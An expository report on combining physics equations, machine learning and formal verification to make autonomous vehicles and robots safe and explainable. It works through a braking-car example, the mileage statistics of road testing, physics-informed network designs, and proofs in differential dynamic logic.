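# Combining physics models, machine learning and formal verification to make autonomous systems explainable

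## Why combine physics, learning and proof

Autonomous systems are machines that choose and carry out their own actions without close human supervision, such as driverless cars, drones, automated trains and some surgical robots. Their software controls a physical body, so a wrong decision can injure someone. To make such a machine safe and understandable, engineers can use equations from physics, machine learning (fitting a component's behaviour to data) and formal verification (mathematical proof about a model of the machine). Combining them helps because each has a weakness that the others partly offset.

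### A car approaching an obstacle

A car moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped lorry must brake in time to avoid hitting it. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt et al., 2020) uses nearly the same case as a teaching example, with a stop sign in place of the lorry. In the paper's example, the car has a position x, a velocity v and an acceleration a, and it must not pass the point m. The physics consists of two equations: position changes at the rate v, and velocity changes at the rate a. They give a stopping distance of v²/2b, where b is the deceleration under full braking. If b is 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop.

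The software makes decisions at intervals, so a safe rule has to allow for the time between them. The car may accelerate only if it could do so for the whole interval and still stop in time. With an interval of 0.1 seconds and a top acceleration of 2 m/s², the car may accelerate until it is about 43 metres from the lorry and must brake if it is any closer.

Anyone can inspect this calculation and ask whether the brakes really achieve 5 m/s². But the equations leave out rain, slope, load and tyre wear. If a wet road cuts b to 3 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 67 metres. A controller designed around the dry figure would still permit acceleration at 50 metres, and even if the car braked immediately from there, it would hit the lorry at 10 metres per second. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) says that analytical models in robotics generally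 are interpretable and sometimes come with guarantees, but that simplifying assumptions limit their accuracy. For some tasks, such as a robot hand working in constant contact with objects, engineers often cannot derive a usable model at all, says *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*, the report of a 2024 research seminar by Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues.

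Learning can fill this gap. A neural network trained on thousands of recorded stops could predict deceleration from wheel slip and temperature without anyone writing down the physics of rubber on wet asphalt. The car also needs learning to find the lorry, because the equations take the point m as given, but a real car has to work it out from cameras, radar or laser ranging. Learning can even control the car. *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, observes how each sequence turns out, and raises the probability of actions that have tended to end well. The method needs very few assumptions about the machine.

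Machine learning alone does not provide assurance that a system will behave correctly. Speed and distance vary continuously, so no number of trials can cover every action in every state. Getting that assurance by inspecting the network is no easier. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes networks with thousands of parameters, trained on millions of data points, and classifiers that give the wrong label after input changes too small for a person to notice.

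A proof does reach all the states. For the braking rule it can establish that the car never passes m, for every speed and distance from which a stop was possible at the outset and however many decisions the software makes. But it does so for the modelled car. In the wet-road crash the theorem is still true; the road did not satisfy its assumptions. Fulton and colleagues list three assumptions that proofs of this kind usually need:

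- The system already has a symbolic description of its surroundings, such as obstacle positions within a known error.
- The designer knows the full range of actions that the machine and everyone around it might take.
- The equations of motion are accurate enough to predict the quantities that matter for safety.

Physics models, machine learning and formal verification all have difficulty with real traffic, so they are usually combined, with each doing a different job. Physics determines the form of the model. Learned components handle perception, the effects the equations miss, and the choice among permitted actions. The proof covers the rule that decides which actions are permitted, which is small enough to verify. Safety still depends on the accuracy of the rule's inputs. Platzer argues that proof can remove safety-relevant error from the control side only if sensor errors stay within a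 bound, and calls justifying that bound the true remaining challenge.

### Basic terms

"Hybrid" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses "hybrid system" for a system that mixes discrete and continuous change. The braking car is one, even if nothing in it is learned, because its software acts in steps while its motion is smooth. "Hybrid model" often means a model with one part taken from physical law and another learned from data, such as a model of tyre grip, and it need not contain any discrete step. To avoid confusion, this report calls the second kind a physics-learning model.

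| Term | Meaning | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Learned component | Any part whose behaviour comes from fitting to data, usually a neural network | The distance estimate from camera images |
| Policy | The rule, often learned, that turns what the machine observes into its next action | The choice to brake or accelerate |
| Closed loop | Controller and physical system together, each responding to the other over time | Braking lowers the speed, which alters the next decision |
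| Specification | A precise statement of what the system must always or never do | Never pass the point m |
| Formal verification | Mathematical proof, usually computer-checked, that a model meets its specification in every case the model allows | A proof that the braking rule keeps x at or below m |
| Invariant | A condition that, once true, stays true however the modelled system runs | Enough room remains to stop |
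| Certificate | A function or proof object whose properties, once checked, establish safety or stability | The quantity 2b(m − x) − v², if it provably never falls below zero |
| Reachable set | All states the system could be in at a given time, given its possible starts and disturbances | Every position and speed possible two seconds from now |
| Counterexample | A specific case in which the specification fails | Full braking from 50 metres, in a model that includes rain |
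| Model error bound | A limit on how far a prediction can be from what really happens | Real deceleration lies within 0.5 m/s² of the prediction |
| Statistical guarantee | A guarantee that holds with a stated probability, given assumptions about how the data were drawn | The distance estimate is within 2 metres in 99% of similar cases |
| Monitor | A program that checks during operation whether the system still matches its verified model | An alarm when the car slows less than the model predicts |
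| Safety filter | A component that changes a proposed action only when needed to keep the system safe | "Accelerate" becomes "brake" at 42 metres |

### What "explainable" can mean

Researchers call these systems explainable for quite different reasons, and a machine can deserve the word in one sense while failing in the others.

Sometimes the word describes a model whose parts have physical meaning. Fulton and Platzer use it this way when they prefer differential equations to large state machines, which are long lists of states and the transitions between them. Unlike a weight deep inside a neural network, b corresponds to something a mechanic can measure on a test track. Models that combine physics and learning fall somewhere between. Piccinini and colleagues say only that built-in physics can "potentially" improve interpretability, and their caution seems right, since putting an equation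 next to a network does not give the network's weights a meaning.

The word can also refer to a reason, open to checking, why an action is safe. At 50 metres on a dry road the car may accelerate because 50 is more than the 43 metres the rule demands. In Platzer's approach each risky action carries a condition of this sort, and the attempt at proof exposes any that the designer forgot, because without them the proof does not go through. Seshia and colleagues want such conditions to serve the people around the machine as well. A vehicle should monitor what it assumes about its surroundings, and where there is a human operator those assumptions should translate into terms the operator can follow, as a warning of why the vehicle may fail to meet its specification. (Whether people in fact understand such statements is an empirical matter.)

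A passenger or an accident investigator is most likely to ask why the car did this and not something else. At 50 metres the rule permits both accelerating and braking. If the car brakes, the reason lies in the policy, perhaps in a learned preference for comfort or a quirk of the training data. The proof doesn't include that reason, because the verified model deliberately leaves the choice open. Platzer considers this openness an advantage, since the learner keeps its flexibility and the model need not change, but it also means that a safety proof explains very little of what the car does.

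Other tools have to supply that account. Seshia and colleagues suggest borrowing counterfactual reasoning from formal methods, where researchers already use it to explain failures. An example is asking whether the car would have braked if the camera had labelled the lorry correctly. At the seminar that Jansen and colleagues report on, Clemens Dubslaff presented compact decision diagrams, which lay out a control strategy as a branching series of tests, and argued that smaller diagrams explain better. Such a diagram shows which action the strategy takes in each case, but not why training produced that strategy.

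### Why test driving is weak evidence about deaths

Test driving alone, without models or proofs, can show convincingly that a car has few ordinary crashes. It usually can't show the same for deaths, because they are so rare that the car would have to drive an impractical number of miles.

Let r be the rate of deaths per mile. If the rate is constant and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the developer needs a run so long that a car with rate r would get through it without a death at most 5% of the time. That requires e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln(20)/r, or about 3/r. (This is not the same as a 95% probability that the car is safe. It says how surprising the clean record would be if the car were not.)

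Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, applied this to the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The death rate for 2025 is nearly the same, at 1.10, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

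The 275 million miles is a minimum, and a single death during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7/r, or 435 million miles. If the developer wants to estimate a rate near the human one to within 20%, the test has to run until about 96 people have died, which Kalra and Paddock put at 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the 3/r formula gives only about 4 million miles for them. Fleets have grown enormously since 2016, but even Waymo, with 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, publishes no separate result for deaths because it considers the mileage still too small for statistical significance.

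Evidence from verification can reduce the road testing needed to show that a car is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated by how much in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose that before any road test an assessor is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple, verified fallback can always bring it to a safe stop. The least favourable belief consistent with that confidence puts the other 10% on a death rate just above the human one, which takes the most miles without a death to rule out. The odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver then start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Road testing has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million such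 miles.

The comparison with 275 million is rough because the confidence here is of a different kind, a probability that depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. The saving also depends on the 90% being right. Zhao and colleagues would base that figure on how often systems with similar proofs turned out to be free of faults. Driverless cars have a short history, so for now the figure is closer to an assumption than a measurement.

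Software updates can increase the mileage required, because the calculation assumes that the car doesn't change. Suppose the 69 million miles are complete and the developer releases an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles still count. At 99% certainty, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than the original car needed. Fulton and colleagues go further, arguing that under a purely statistical approach even a slight modification should trigger complete recertification.

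Much of the appeal of proof is that it can remain valid when the learned policy changes. A theorem about the braking rule does not depend on how the policy learned to drive, so it still holds if developers retrain the policy and keep the same braking rule. If they fit new brakes or a new camera, they have to check the theorem's assumptions again.

### From verified controllers to learned ones

Piccinini and colleagues trace neural-network controllers for robot arms to the 1970s, and by 1988 a system called ALVINN was driving directly from sensor readings. Robotics still relied mainly on analytical models during those decades, and researchers developed proofs for those models. Between 2009 and 2015 they verified hybrid-system models of the European Train Control System, adaptive cruise control, quadcopters and a proposed American protocol for avoiding mid-air collisions. Most of these models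 track a few positions and velocities. The aircraft protocol was already difficult to verify because its policy, computed in advance by optimisation, spans half a trillion regions of possible states. Platzer judges that verification would have been infeasible without symbolic abstractions to summarise those regions.

In July 2016 Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry published the first version of their "Verified AI" agenda, which explained why learning upsets the standard verification procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and checks whether the property holds, usually giving a counterexample if it doesn't. But nobody can list every relevant feature of rush-hour traffic, nobody has a formal definition of "pedestrian" to check an image classifier against, and a system that keeps learning stops matching its model. The agenda also called for verification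 software that could cope with the scale, and for design methods that make a system correct from the start. It proposed getting around the missing definitions by specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as keeping a minimum distance from any object, without an exact specification for the classifier. The specification in the braking example, x ≤ m, has this form and does not mention the camera.

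In 2018 Fulton and Platzer let a reinforcement learner choose freely among actions that a verified model permitted. In 2019 they addressed cases where no single model deserves that much trust. They gave the learner several candidate models and selected between them during operation, so safety required only that at least one was correct. Open environments remained difficult. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of American workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) concluded that an assurance argument is useful only in the context it was made for, and that it should adapt as that context changes.

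Research on models that combine physics and learning developed largely alongside this work. An early example from 2010 put the equations of a rigid robot arm inside a statistical model, which then learned from data the forces needed to move the arm. The survey by Piccinini and colleagues, which covers work up to August 2026, cites 232 works that build physics into robot learning in some way. According to the survey, stronger physical assumptions can make a model easier to interpret and more reliable in unfamiliar conditions, but they may also prevent it from representing behaviour that departs from the assumed laws.

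## Putting physics equations and learned components in one model

Engineers can build physical knowledge into a model with learned components through its training data, its internal structure, or its training objective. The choice determines whether a physical law still constrains the model after training, and whether the law holds exactly or only approximately. Even when the model predicts well, a parameter such as a friction coefficient may not represent the physical quantity it is named after.

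### Three places where physics can enter

Piccinini and colleagues sort the field by these three places and call the results physics-guided, physics-encoded and physics-informed learning.

| Where physics enters | Example in a car | Does it still act after training? | Does it enforce the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and data (physics-guided) | A vehicle equation gives a first estimate of sideways speed, and a network refines it | Yes if the calculation stays in the running system; no if it only shaped the training data | Usually not, because the network can depart from it |
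| Architecture (physics-encoded) | A network predicts tyre force, and Newton's law converts it into acceleration | Yes | Yes, for whatever the structure expresses |
| Training loss (physics-informed) | Training penalises predicted speeds that break the braking equation | Only through the weights it left behind | No, it only encourages it |

In the survey, 71% of the methods put the physics in the architecture, 16% in the inputs or data, and 13% in the loss. Only 4% combine two of these approaches.

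A model can enforce a physical property and still be inaccurate. Many robot models, for example, need an inertia matrix M, which relates joint speeds to kinetic energy. A network can output a triangular matrix L with positive diagonal entries, and the model then sets M = LLᵀ. This guarantees that a moving robot has positive kinetic energy whatever numbers the network produces, but the inertia can still be wrong.

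### A known equation with a learned correction

The oldest and most common way to repair an imperfect physics model, according to the survey *Integrating Scientific Knowledge with Machine Learning for Engineering and Environmental Systems* (2020), is to train a second model on its errors. Engineers keep the known equation f and add a learned correction r, called the residual:

x′ = f(x, u) + r(x, u)

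Here x is the state of the machine, u is the control input, and the prime marks a rate of change. For a car coasting in neutral at speed v, a simple version is v′ = −cv + r(v). The term −cv is friction proportional to speed, and r(v) covers everything else, such as air drag. During training, software starts from a recorded speed, uses the equation to calculate the speeds that follow, and compares them with the recording. It then adjusts c and the network's weights to reduce the difference.

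TossingBot, one of the systems in the survey by Piccinini and colleagues, is a robot arm that throws objects beyond its own reach. A ballistic formula gives the release velocity, and a neural network corrects it for air resistance, uneven mass and an off-centre grip. The combination threw more accurately than either the formula or a network alone.

A network can also take the place of one unknown term inside an equation. Engineers call the result a universal differential equation. For the braking car it could be

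m v′ = −F(slip, temperature) − kv²

where m is the car's mass, kv² is air drag and F is a network that predicts tyre force. Newton's law and the drag formula stay as they are. Nobody has to measure F directly, because training can work backwards through the numerical solver to find how a change in force at one moment would have altered the speeds recorded later. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, use the same idea for an ecosystem in which biologists know how each species grows alone but not how the species affect one another. Networks fill in the interactions, and extra constraints can keep the total biomass fixed or limit how many species interact.

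The two forms overlap, since the coasting equation is also a differential equation with a network in it. It is more useful to distinguish models by whether the learned term has a defined physical role. F is a force, so engineers can compare it with tyre measurements and require that it never push a braking car forwards. The residual r is harder to check because it is whatever the other terms leave out.

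Either form can reduce the need for data. Piccinini and colleagues describe a model of a six-rotor drone that combines rigid-body equations with learned thrust and aerodynamic effects. It needed only three minutes of training data for long-range prediction and control. They also warn that guarantees and interpretability may apply only to the analytical part of such a model. Limiting the learned part's error requires further assumptions, which a later section covers.

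### Building energy accounting into a network

Sometimes engineers don't know the equations of a machine but do know that it cannot create energy. A port-Hamiltonian network builds that fact into its architecture. The name comes from the Hamiltonian H, the total stored energy written as a function of the state, and from "ports" such as motors, through which energy enters or leaves. The model has the form

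x′ = (J − R)∇H + Gu,  y = Gᵀ∇H

where ∇H lists how steeply the energy changes with each state variable. The matrix J moves energy between stores, for example from height to speed. R removes energy, as friction does, and G describes how the input u supplies it. The output y pairs with u so that their product is power, as velocity pairs with force.

Neural networks can learn H, J, R and G from data, but the energy accounting works only if J is skew-symmetric (Jᵀ = −J) and R never adds energy. Drgoňa and colleagues describe a construction that makes both automatic. One network outputs an unrestricted matrix S, and the model uses J = S − Sᵀ. Another outputs an unrestricted matrix L, and the model uses R = LLᵀ. The stored energy then changes at the rate

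dH/dt = ∇HᵀJ∇H − ∇HᵀR∇H + yᵀu

The term with J is always zero because qᵀJq is a single number for any vector q, so it equals its transpose, qᵀJᵀq, which is −qᵀJq since Jᵀ = −J. The term with R, qᵀLLᵀq, is the squared length of Lᵀq, so it cannot be negative. Therefore dH/dt ≤ yᵀu, which means that stored energy never grows faster than the ports supply it. This property is called passivity if H also has a lower bound.

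For a car on a flat road, the state is position and momentum p = mv, and the energy is H = p²/2m. S is zero except for a 1 in its upper right corner, and L is zero except for √d in its lower right corner. Position then changes at the rate v, momentum at the rate −dv + u, and energy at the rate uv − dv², which is the engine's power minus the loss to friction.

*Compositional Learning of Dynamical System Models Using Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the inequality holds whatever energy function the network learns. It would hold even with random weights, so it is not evidence that the model is accurate. Engineers who know that a system loses no energy can set R to zero, and *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the learned equations then conserve H exactly when there is no input. However, a computer solves those equations in finite steps, and Piccinini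 and colleagues caution that long predictions keep the energy balance only with numerical methods designed to preserve it.

H also does not have to be the real energy. If training doubles H and halves both J and R, the predicted motion is identical, so state data alone cannot determine the scale of H, though measurements of the output y would. *Compositional Learning* avoids this particular rescaling by assuming that J is known in advance.

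Passivity also does not ensure that the model comes to rest where the real machine does. Suppose a machine has one state variable x, a true resting point at 0, no input, and R = 1, so that x′ = −dH/dx. If the network learns H = ½(x − 0.1)², the energy is never negative and never rises, but the model drifts away from 0 and settles at 0.1. The model can still leave 0 even if the slope of H is zero there. For example, H = ¼(x² − 1)² has a local maximum at 0 and gives x′ = x − x³, so the smallest push sends the model to 1 or −1.

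A stable resting point therefore requires H to have a minimum there. The system also needs friction to come to rest, since a frictionless pendulum swings forever. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that convergence to a particular minimum depends on which motions dissipate no energy.

*Learning Stable and Passive Neural Differential Equations* (2024) builds in a known resting point x* by defining the energy as H = ½|g(x) − g(x*)|², where g is a network that can stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits. The energy is zero at x*, grows in every direction and has no other low points. The model therefore cannot represent a machine with several resting positions, such as a switch. Another option is a network whose energy function is always convex, like a bowl, but Drgoňa and colleagues consider that restrictive too.

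### Putting physics in the training loss

Physics-informed training leaves the architecture alone. Suppose a network takes a time t and predicts the speed v̂(t) of the coasting car, and engineers believe that v′ = −cv. They train it to minimise

(1/N) Σ (v(tᵢ) − v̂(tᵢ))² + (λ/M) Σ (v̂′(tⱼ) + cv̂(tⱼ))²

The first sum compares the prediction with N measured speeds. The second measures how far the prediction departs from the equation at M other times. It needs no speed measurements at those times, so the equation can constrain the network where data are scarce. The weight λ sets how much the physics counts relative to the data.

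After training, the network runs without the equation. A small second sum means that the network nearly satisfied the equation, on average, at the M chosen times. The error could be larger between those times or after the last one, so a proof about the car cannot assume that v̂ satisfies v′ = −cv.

Engineers can apply the same law, such as energy balance, through the loss or through the architecture. In one system that Piccinini and colleagues review, training penalises any gap between the power the motors supply and the rate at which the learned energy changes, so the model satisfies the energy balance only as well as training made it. The architecture of a port-Hamiltonian network guarantees that balance for every possible setting of the weights.

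The loss works with almost any network, but it needs equations that software can differentiate, which makes collisions and other abrupt contact difficult to handle. An incorrect equation also biases the network. If the real car slows partly because of air drag, the equation v′ = −cv conflicts with the data, and λ only sets the balance between them. Piccinini and colleagues note that more data alone may not remove this kind of bias.

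### How a good fit can hide the wrong friction

The coasting model v′ = −cv + r(v) appears to separate friction from everything else. But pick any other value c* and change the learned part to r(v) + (c* − c)v. Then

−c*v + r(v) + (c* − c)v = −cv + r(v)

and the prediction is the same at every speed. Suppose the true friction coefficient is 0.02 per second and air drag contributes −0.0004v². A model with a coefficient of 0.05 fits perfectly if its network learns −0.0004v² + 0.03v. No test drive can separate the two versions, because they are the same function divided up differently. A mechanic who took 0.05 for the car's friction would be wrong by a factor of 2.5.

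When a model combines a physics equation with a neural network, a flexible enough network can reach nearly the same low error for every value of the equation's physical constant, so minimising the error gives no reason to prefer the true value (Takeishi, 2026, *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*). The equation is still readable, but its fitted constant may not describe the real machine. *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System* (2023) reports the same ambiguity in a motion controller for medical imaging equipment.

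Data can also fail to distinguish laws that really are different. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object circling a fixed centre at a distance of 1. An inverse-square pull, like gravity, and a spring-like pull that grows with distance can produce exactly the same orbit and timing, so even an endless, noise-free recording would not show which law applies. In this case, a new experiment can distinguish them. If the object starts from rest at a distance of 2, the inward acceleration is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring law.

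By time 0.4 in the paper's units, the two predicted distances differ by about 0.138. If the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and both laws seemed equally likely beforehand, choosing between them from one reading would give the wrong law about 25% of the time. Averaging the readings from ten releases cuts that to about 1.5%. For cars, recording more motorway cruising at a steady speed is like recording more orbits, and it cannot show how resistance changes as the car slows.

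Yuan and Liu also calculate how much data it takes to recover a law when all that is known is that it has no abrupt jumps. With noisy readings of the state, the minimum amount of data for a squared error ε grows as ε^(−(d+4)/2), where d is the number of state and control variables. Halving the squared error multiplies that minimum by 16 if d is 4, and by 128 if d is 10. If engineers already know the form of the equation and lack only one constant, halving the squared error normally takes about twice the data. This is a strong argument for using physics, provided the form is correct.

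### Keeping the constant meaningful, and the cost

The usual remedy is to penalise the size of the residual, so that the network fits only what the equation cannot. This gives a single value of c, though not necessarily the true one. In the coasting example, if the recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 30 m/s, the smallest residual that still fits the data gives a coefficient of 0.029 instead of 0.02. The linear term has absorbed part of the air drag, because that makes the residual smaller. If the data stop at 15 m/s, the coefficient is 0.0245, so the estimated friction depends partly on the range of speeds in the data.

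Takeishi tested several remedies on six tasks. One used simulated data from a damped pendulum. The equation in the model included gravity, with an unknown frequency, but left out the damping, which a network had to supply. Results are averages over five training runs:

| Training method | Error in the frequency | Error in the predicted motion |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise prediction error | 0.0199 | 0.091 |
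| Also penalise the network's weights | 0.0026 | 0.080 |
| Also penalise the network's output | 0.0004 | 0.431 |

Penalising the output made the frequency estimate about 50 times more accurate but the predictions nearly five times worse. The predictions probably worsened because the heavy penalty suppressed the damping along with the unwanted part of the network's output. Takeishi suggests that engineers could fix the physical constant first and then retrain the network, which might recover the lost accuracy.

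Takeishi's own method looks for solutions in which small changes to the network's weights barely affect the error, on the reasoning that a wrong constant needs a finely tuned network to compensate for it. On the pendulum, the three versions of the method had frequency errors of 0.0034 to 0.0040 and prediction errors of about 0.08. The benefit was much greater on measurements from a real wind tunnel, where the known equations ignored a movable hatch. The best version cut the error in the physical constant from 0.696 to 0.019, measured against a reference value because the true one is unknown. The prediction error fell only from 53.1 to 50.9, so someone looking only at predictions would hardly have noticed that the original constant was badly wrong. Takeishi acknowledges that, without assumptions about how the data arose, the method doesn't necessarily find the correct value.

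Engineers can also restrict what the residual can represent. *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning* (2024) proposes residuals that cannot imitate the physics at all. If the physical equation is exactly right, the best fit then has a residual of zero. For the coasting car, engineers might allow only a term in v², and the fit would recover the true 0.02. But if the car also had a dragging brake with a force proportional to speed, this residual could not represent it, and c would absorb the extra force. The restriction is also hard to impose on ordinary neural networks, which can approximate almost any function.

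The X-ray controller uses a milder version, which during training penalises only the part of the network's output that the physical model could have produced. For the coasting car, this would again give a friction value of 0.029. The method attributes behaviour that either part could explain to the physical model by convention, so this value is not a measurement of friction.

Measuring friction requires an experiment that separates it from air drag. Below 2 m/s the car has almost no air drag, and training on data from that range with the same penalty would give a constant of about 0.0206. Engineers who want the constant to represent only friction therefore have to plan the data collection as well as the training.

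### World models with physical internal variables

So far the model's state has consisted of quantities such as speed and position, but many learning systems start from camera images and have no such variables. A world model is a learned model that predicts what a machine will observe next. In these systems, an encoder compresses an image into a list of internal numbers z, a dynamics function predicts the next z, and a decoder turns that prediction back into an image. Information about a car's speed may be spread across dozens of the numbers in z.

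Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, argue that using physics to improve training is not enough and that the internal variables should stand for physical quantities. Their definition has two conditions. There must be a mapping ν that converts z into the physical state, and it must satisfy

ν(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(ν(z)) for every z

For the car, reading off position and speed after the model takes a step must give the same answer as reading them off before the step and applying the true laws of motion. This matters for verification because a specification such as "never pass the point m" is about position, so calculating the reachable set of 64 unexplained numbers gives no physical guarantee.

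In one recommended design, each part of z has a separate role. The encoder is trained so that a change in brightness doesn't alter the position variable, while a real shift in position changes it correctly. Training uses whatever labels exist, even rough ranges. Several small decoders each generate part of the image, because verification software can handle them more easily than one large decoder.

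They tested these ideas on two simple simulations, a cart balancing a pole and a lunar lander. The measures for organising and training z generally reduced errors in predicting the physical state, although training with shifted positions helped the lander more than the cart. For the cart, splitting the decoder into three smaller ones cut the number of parameters by 28%, but the average squared image error rose from 0.029 to 0.052. For the lander, the split cut parameters by 78%, and the error rose from 0.188 to 0.306. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of splitting, because the small decoders also received exact physical states while the large one received unexplained internal numbers.

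Exact physical labels are often unavailable outside simulation. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) replaces them with probability distributions over the physical values. It reports better long-range predictions than purely data-driven models on the same two simulations and on DonkeyCar, a small-scale driving platform. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) proposes constraining only the internal variables that matter for action and leaving appearance to a more flexible part of the model. This seems sensible for driving, since equations of motion don't describe visual details such as a lorry's colour.

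A model can use a variable incorrectly even when people can read it. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) tested separately whether a simple linear formula could recover a physical parameter from the model's internal state and whether the model's forecasts depended on that parameter. In some cases the parameter was easy to read but the forecasts depended on it in the wrong way, while in others it was hard to read but the dependence was consistent with the true physics. A display showing the correct road friction would therefore not show that the predicted stopping distance takes friction into account. The equation in Peper and colleagues' definition does cover this, but checking it for every z requires the true laws of motion, which engineers often lack.

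Extra physical supervision may also make no measurable difference. *EVEWorld* (2026) gave a robot world model additional training signals about contact, object paths and manipulation stages, with labels taken from the instructions and from simple colour and motion rules. The model laziness rate, a measure of failure, was 16.2% with these signals and 17.4% for a matched model without them. The 95% confidence interval for the relative change ran from a 52% fall to a 69% rise, so the experiment could not show whether the signals helped or harmed.

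## Proving a controller safe against equations of motion

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving facts about machines that move continuously while their software acts in discrete steps. An engineer writes the control rule and the equations of motion as one program, states what must never happen, and builds a proof that a computer checks. Platzer published the logic in 2008, and the KeYmaera family of provers implements it. The method works best when the equations contain no learned terms, because the prover can then use exact algebra.

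### Programs that contain physics

Programs in this logic, called hybrid programs, need only a few kinds of statement. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) defines them precisely, and *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) explains them through a series of car models.

| Statement | Effect | In the car |
|---|---|---|
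| x := e | Sets x to the value of e at once | a := −b applies the brakes |
| x := ∗ | Sets x to any number | The driving policy picks an acceleration |
| ?Q | Continues if Q is true, otherwise discards the run | ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A) keeps the acceleration within the car's limits |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Follows the equation for any length of time while Q stays true | Position and speed change, but the speed never drops below zero |
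| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β | Accelerate or brake |
| α; β | Runs α, then β | Decide, then drive |
| α∗ | Repeats α any number of times | One decision cycle after another |

The choice operator ∪ assigns no probabilities to its options. A theorem about it holds however the choice is made, whether by a hand-written rule, a neural network or a coin toss. A failed test ?Q removes that run from the analysis; it doesn't stop the car or raise an alarm. This is harmless when the test rules out an acceleration that the engine cannot produce, but not when it rules out something that could happen on a real road.

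The statement [α]P means that P is true after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run. For the car approaching a stopped lorry at the point m, the safety claim is

start → [(decide; drive)∗] (x ≤ m)

In words, if the car begins in an acceptable state, it has not passed m after any number of decision cycles. The two parts of the program are

decide = (?room; a := ∗; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A)) ∪ (a := −b)

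drive = t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T}

Here A is the maximum acceleration, b is the deceleration under full braking, and "room" is a condition the engineer still has to find. When it holds, the policy may choose any acceleration within the car's limits. Otherwise it must brake fully. The clock t restarts at each decision, and the limit t ≤ T means the software decides again within T seconds.

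A property that holds after every run also holds at every moment of the drive. The differential equation may stop at any time up to T, so each moment is the end of some run.

The star is the difficult part of the claim, since nobody can check an unlimited number of cycles one at a time. The prover uses induction instead. The engineer proposes an invariant J, and the loop rule demands three proofs:

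1. J is true at the start.
2. If J is true before a cycle, it is true after that cycle.
3. Whenever J is true, the car is safe.

The invariant J must exclude states that are safe now but from which a collision is unavoidable. The safety condition x ≤ m doesn't exclude them, so using it as J makes the third proof trivial but the second one fail. For example, a car one metre from the lorry at 20 metres per second satisfies x ≤ m, but no brakes can stop it in time.

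### Deriving the braking rule

The car's invariant is that enough room remains to stop, or v² ≤ 2b(m − x). To find out which actions preserve it, consider the margin that serves as the car's certificate:

S = 2b(m − x) − v²

Multiplied by half the car's mass, S is the energy the brakes could absorb before the lorry minus the energy the car now has. Since x′ = v and v′ = a, it changes at the rate

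S′ = −2bv − 2va = −2v(b + a)

Under full braking a = −b, so S′ is zero and the margin stays exactly where it was. Braking therefore always preserves the invariant. Under any weaker braking, and under acceleration, S falls for as long as the car moves, and it falls fastest at a = A. Its lowest value in a cycle comes at the end of T seconds of full acceleration. By then the car has covered vT + AT²/2 and reached the speed v + AT, so S is still at least zero if

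m − x ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2b

This is the missing condition "room", and it puts the earlier braking rule into symbols.

A car travelling at 20 m/s with a top acceleration of 2 m/s² could cover 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 m/s in one control cycle of 0.1 seconds. Brakes that achieve 6 m/s², slightly better than the 5 m/s² in the earlier example, would then stop it in 20.2²/12, or 34.0 metres, so the gap must be at least 36.0 metres. Stopping from 20 m/s would take only 33.3 metres, and the other 2.7 metres allow for the time until the next decision. If the software decided only every half second, the gap would have to be at least 47.0 metres.

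The other two obligations have short proofs. The invariant holds initially because the theorem assumes the car starts with room to stop. It also implies the safety condition, m − x ≥ 0, because v² can't be negative.

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) proves this rule safe with this invariant in KeYmaera X, the newest of the provers. It leaves A, b and T as symbols, so one theorem covers every car for which these values are positive. In the paper's design, a separate program does the ordinary driving, and the verified rule only checks the acceleration that program requests. The proof assumes nothing about the program except that its requests stay within fixed limits.

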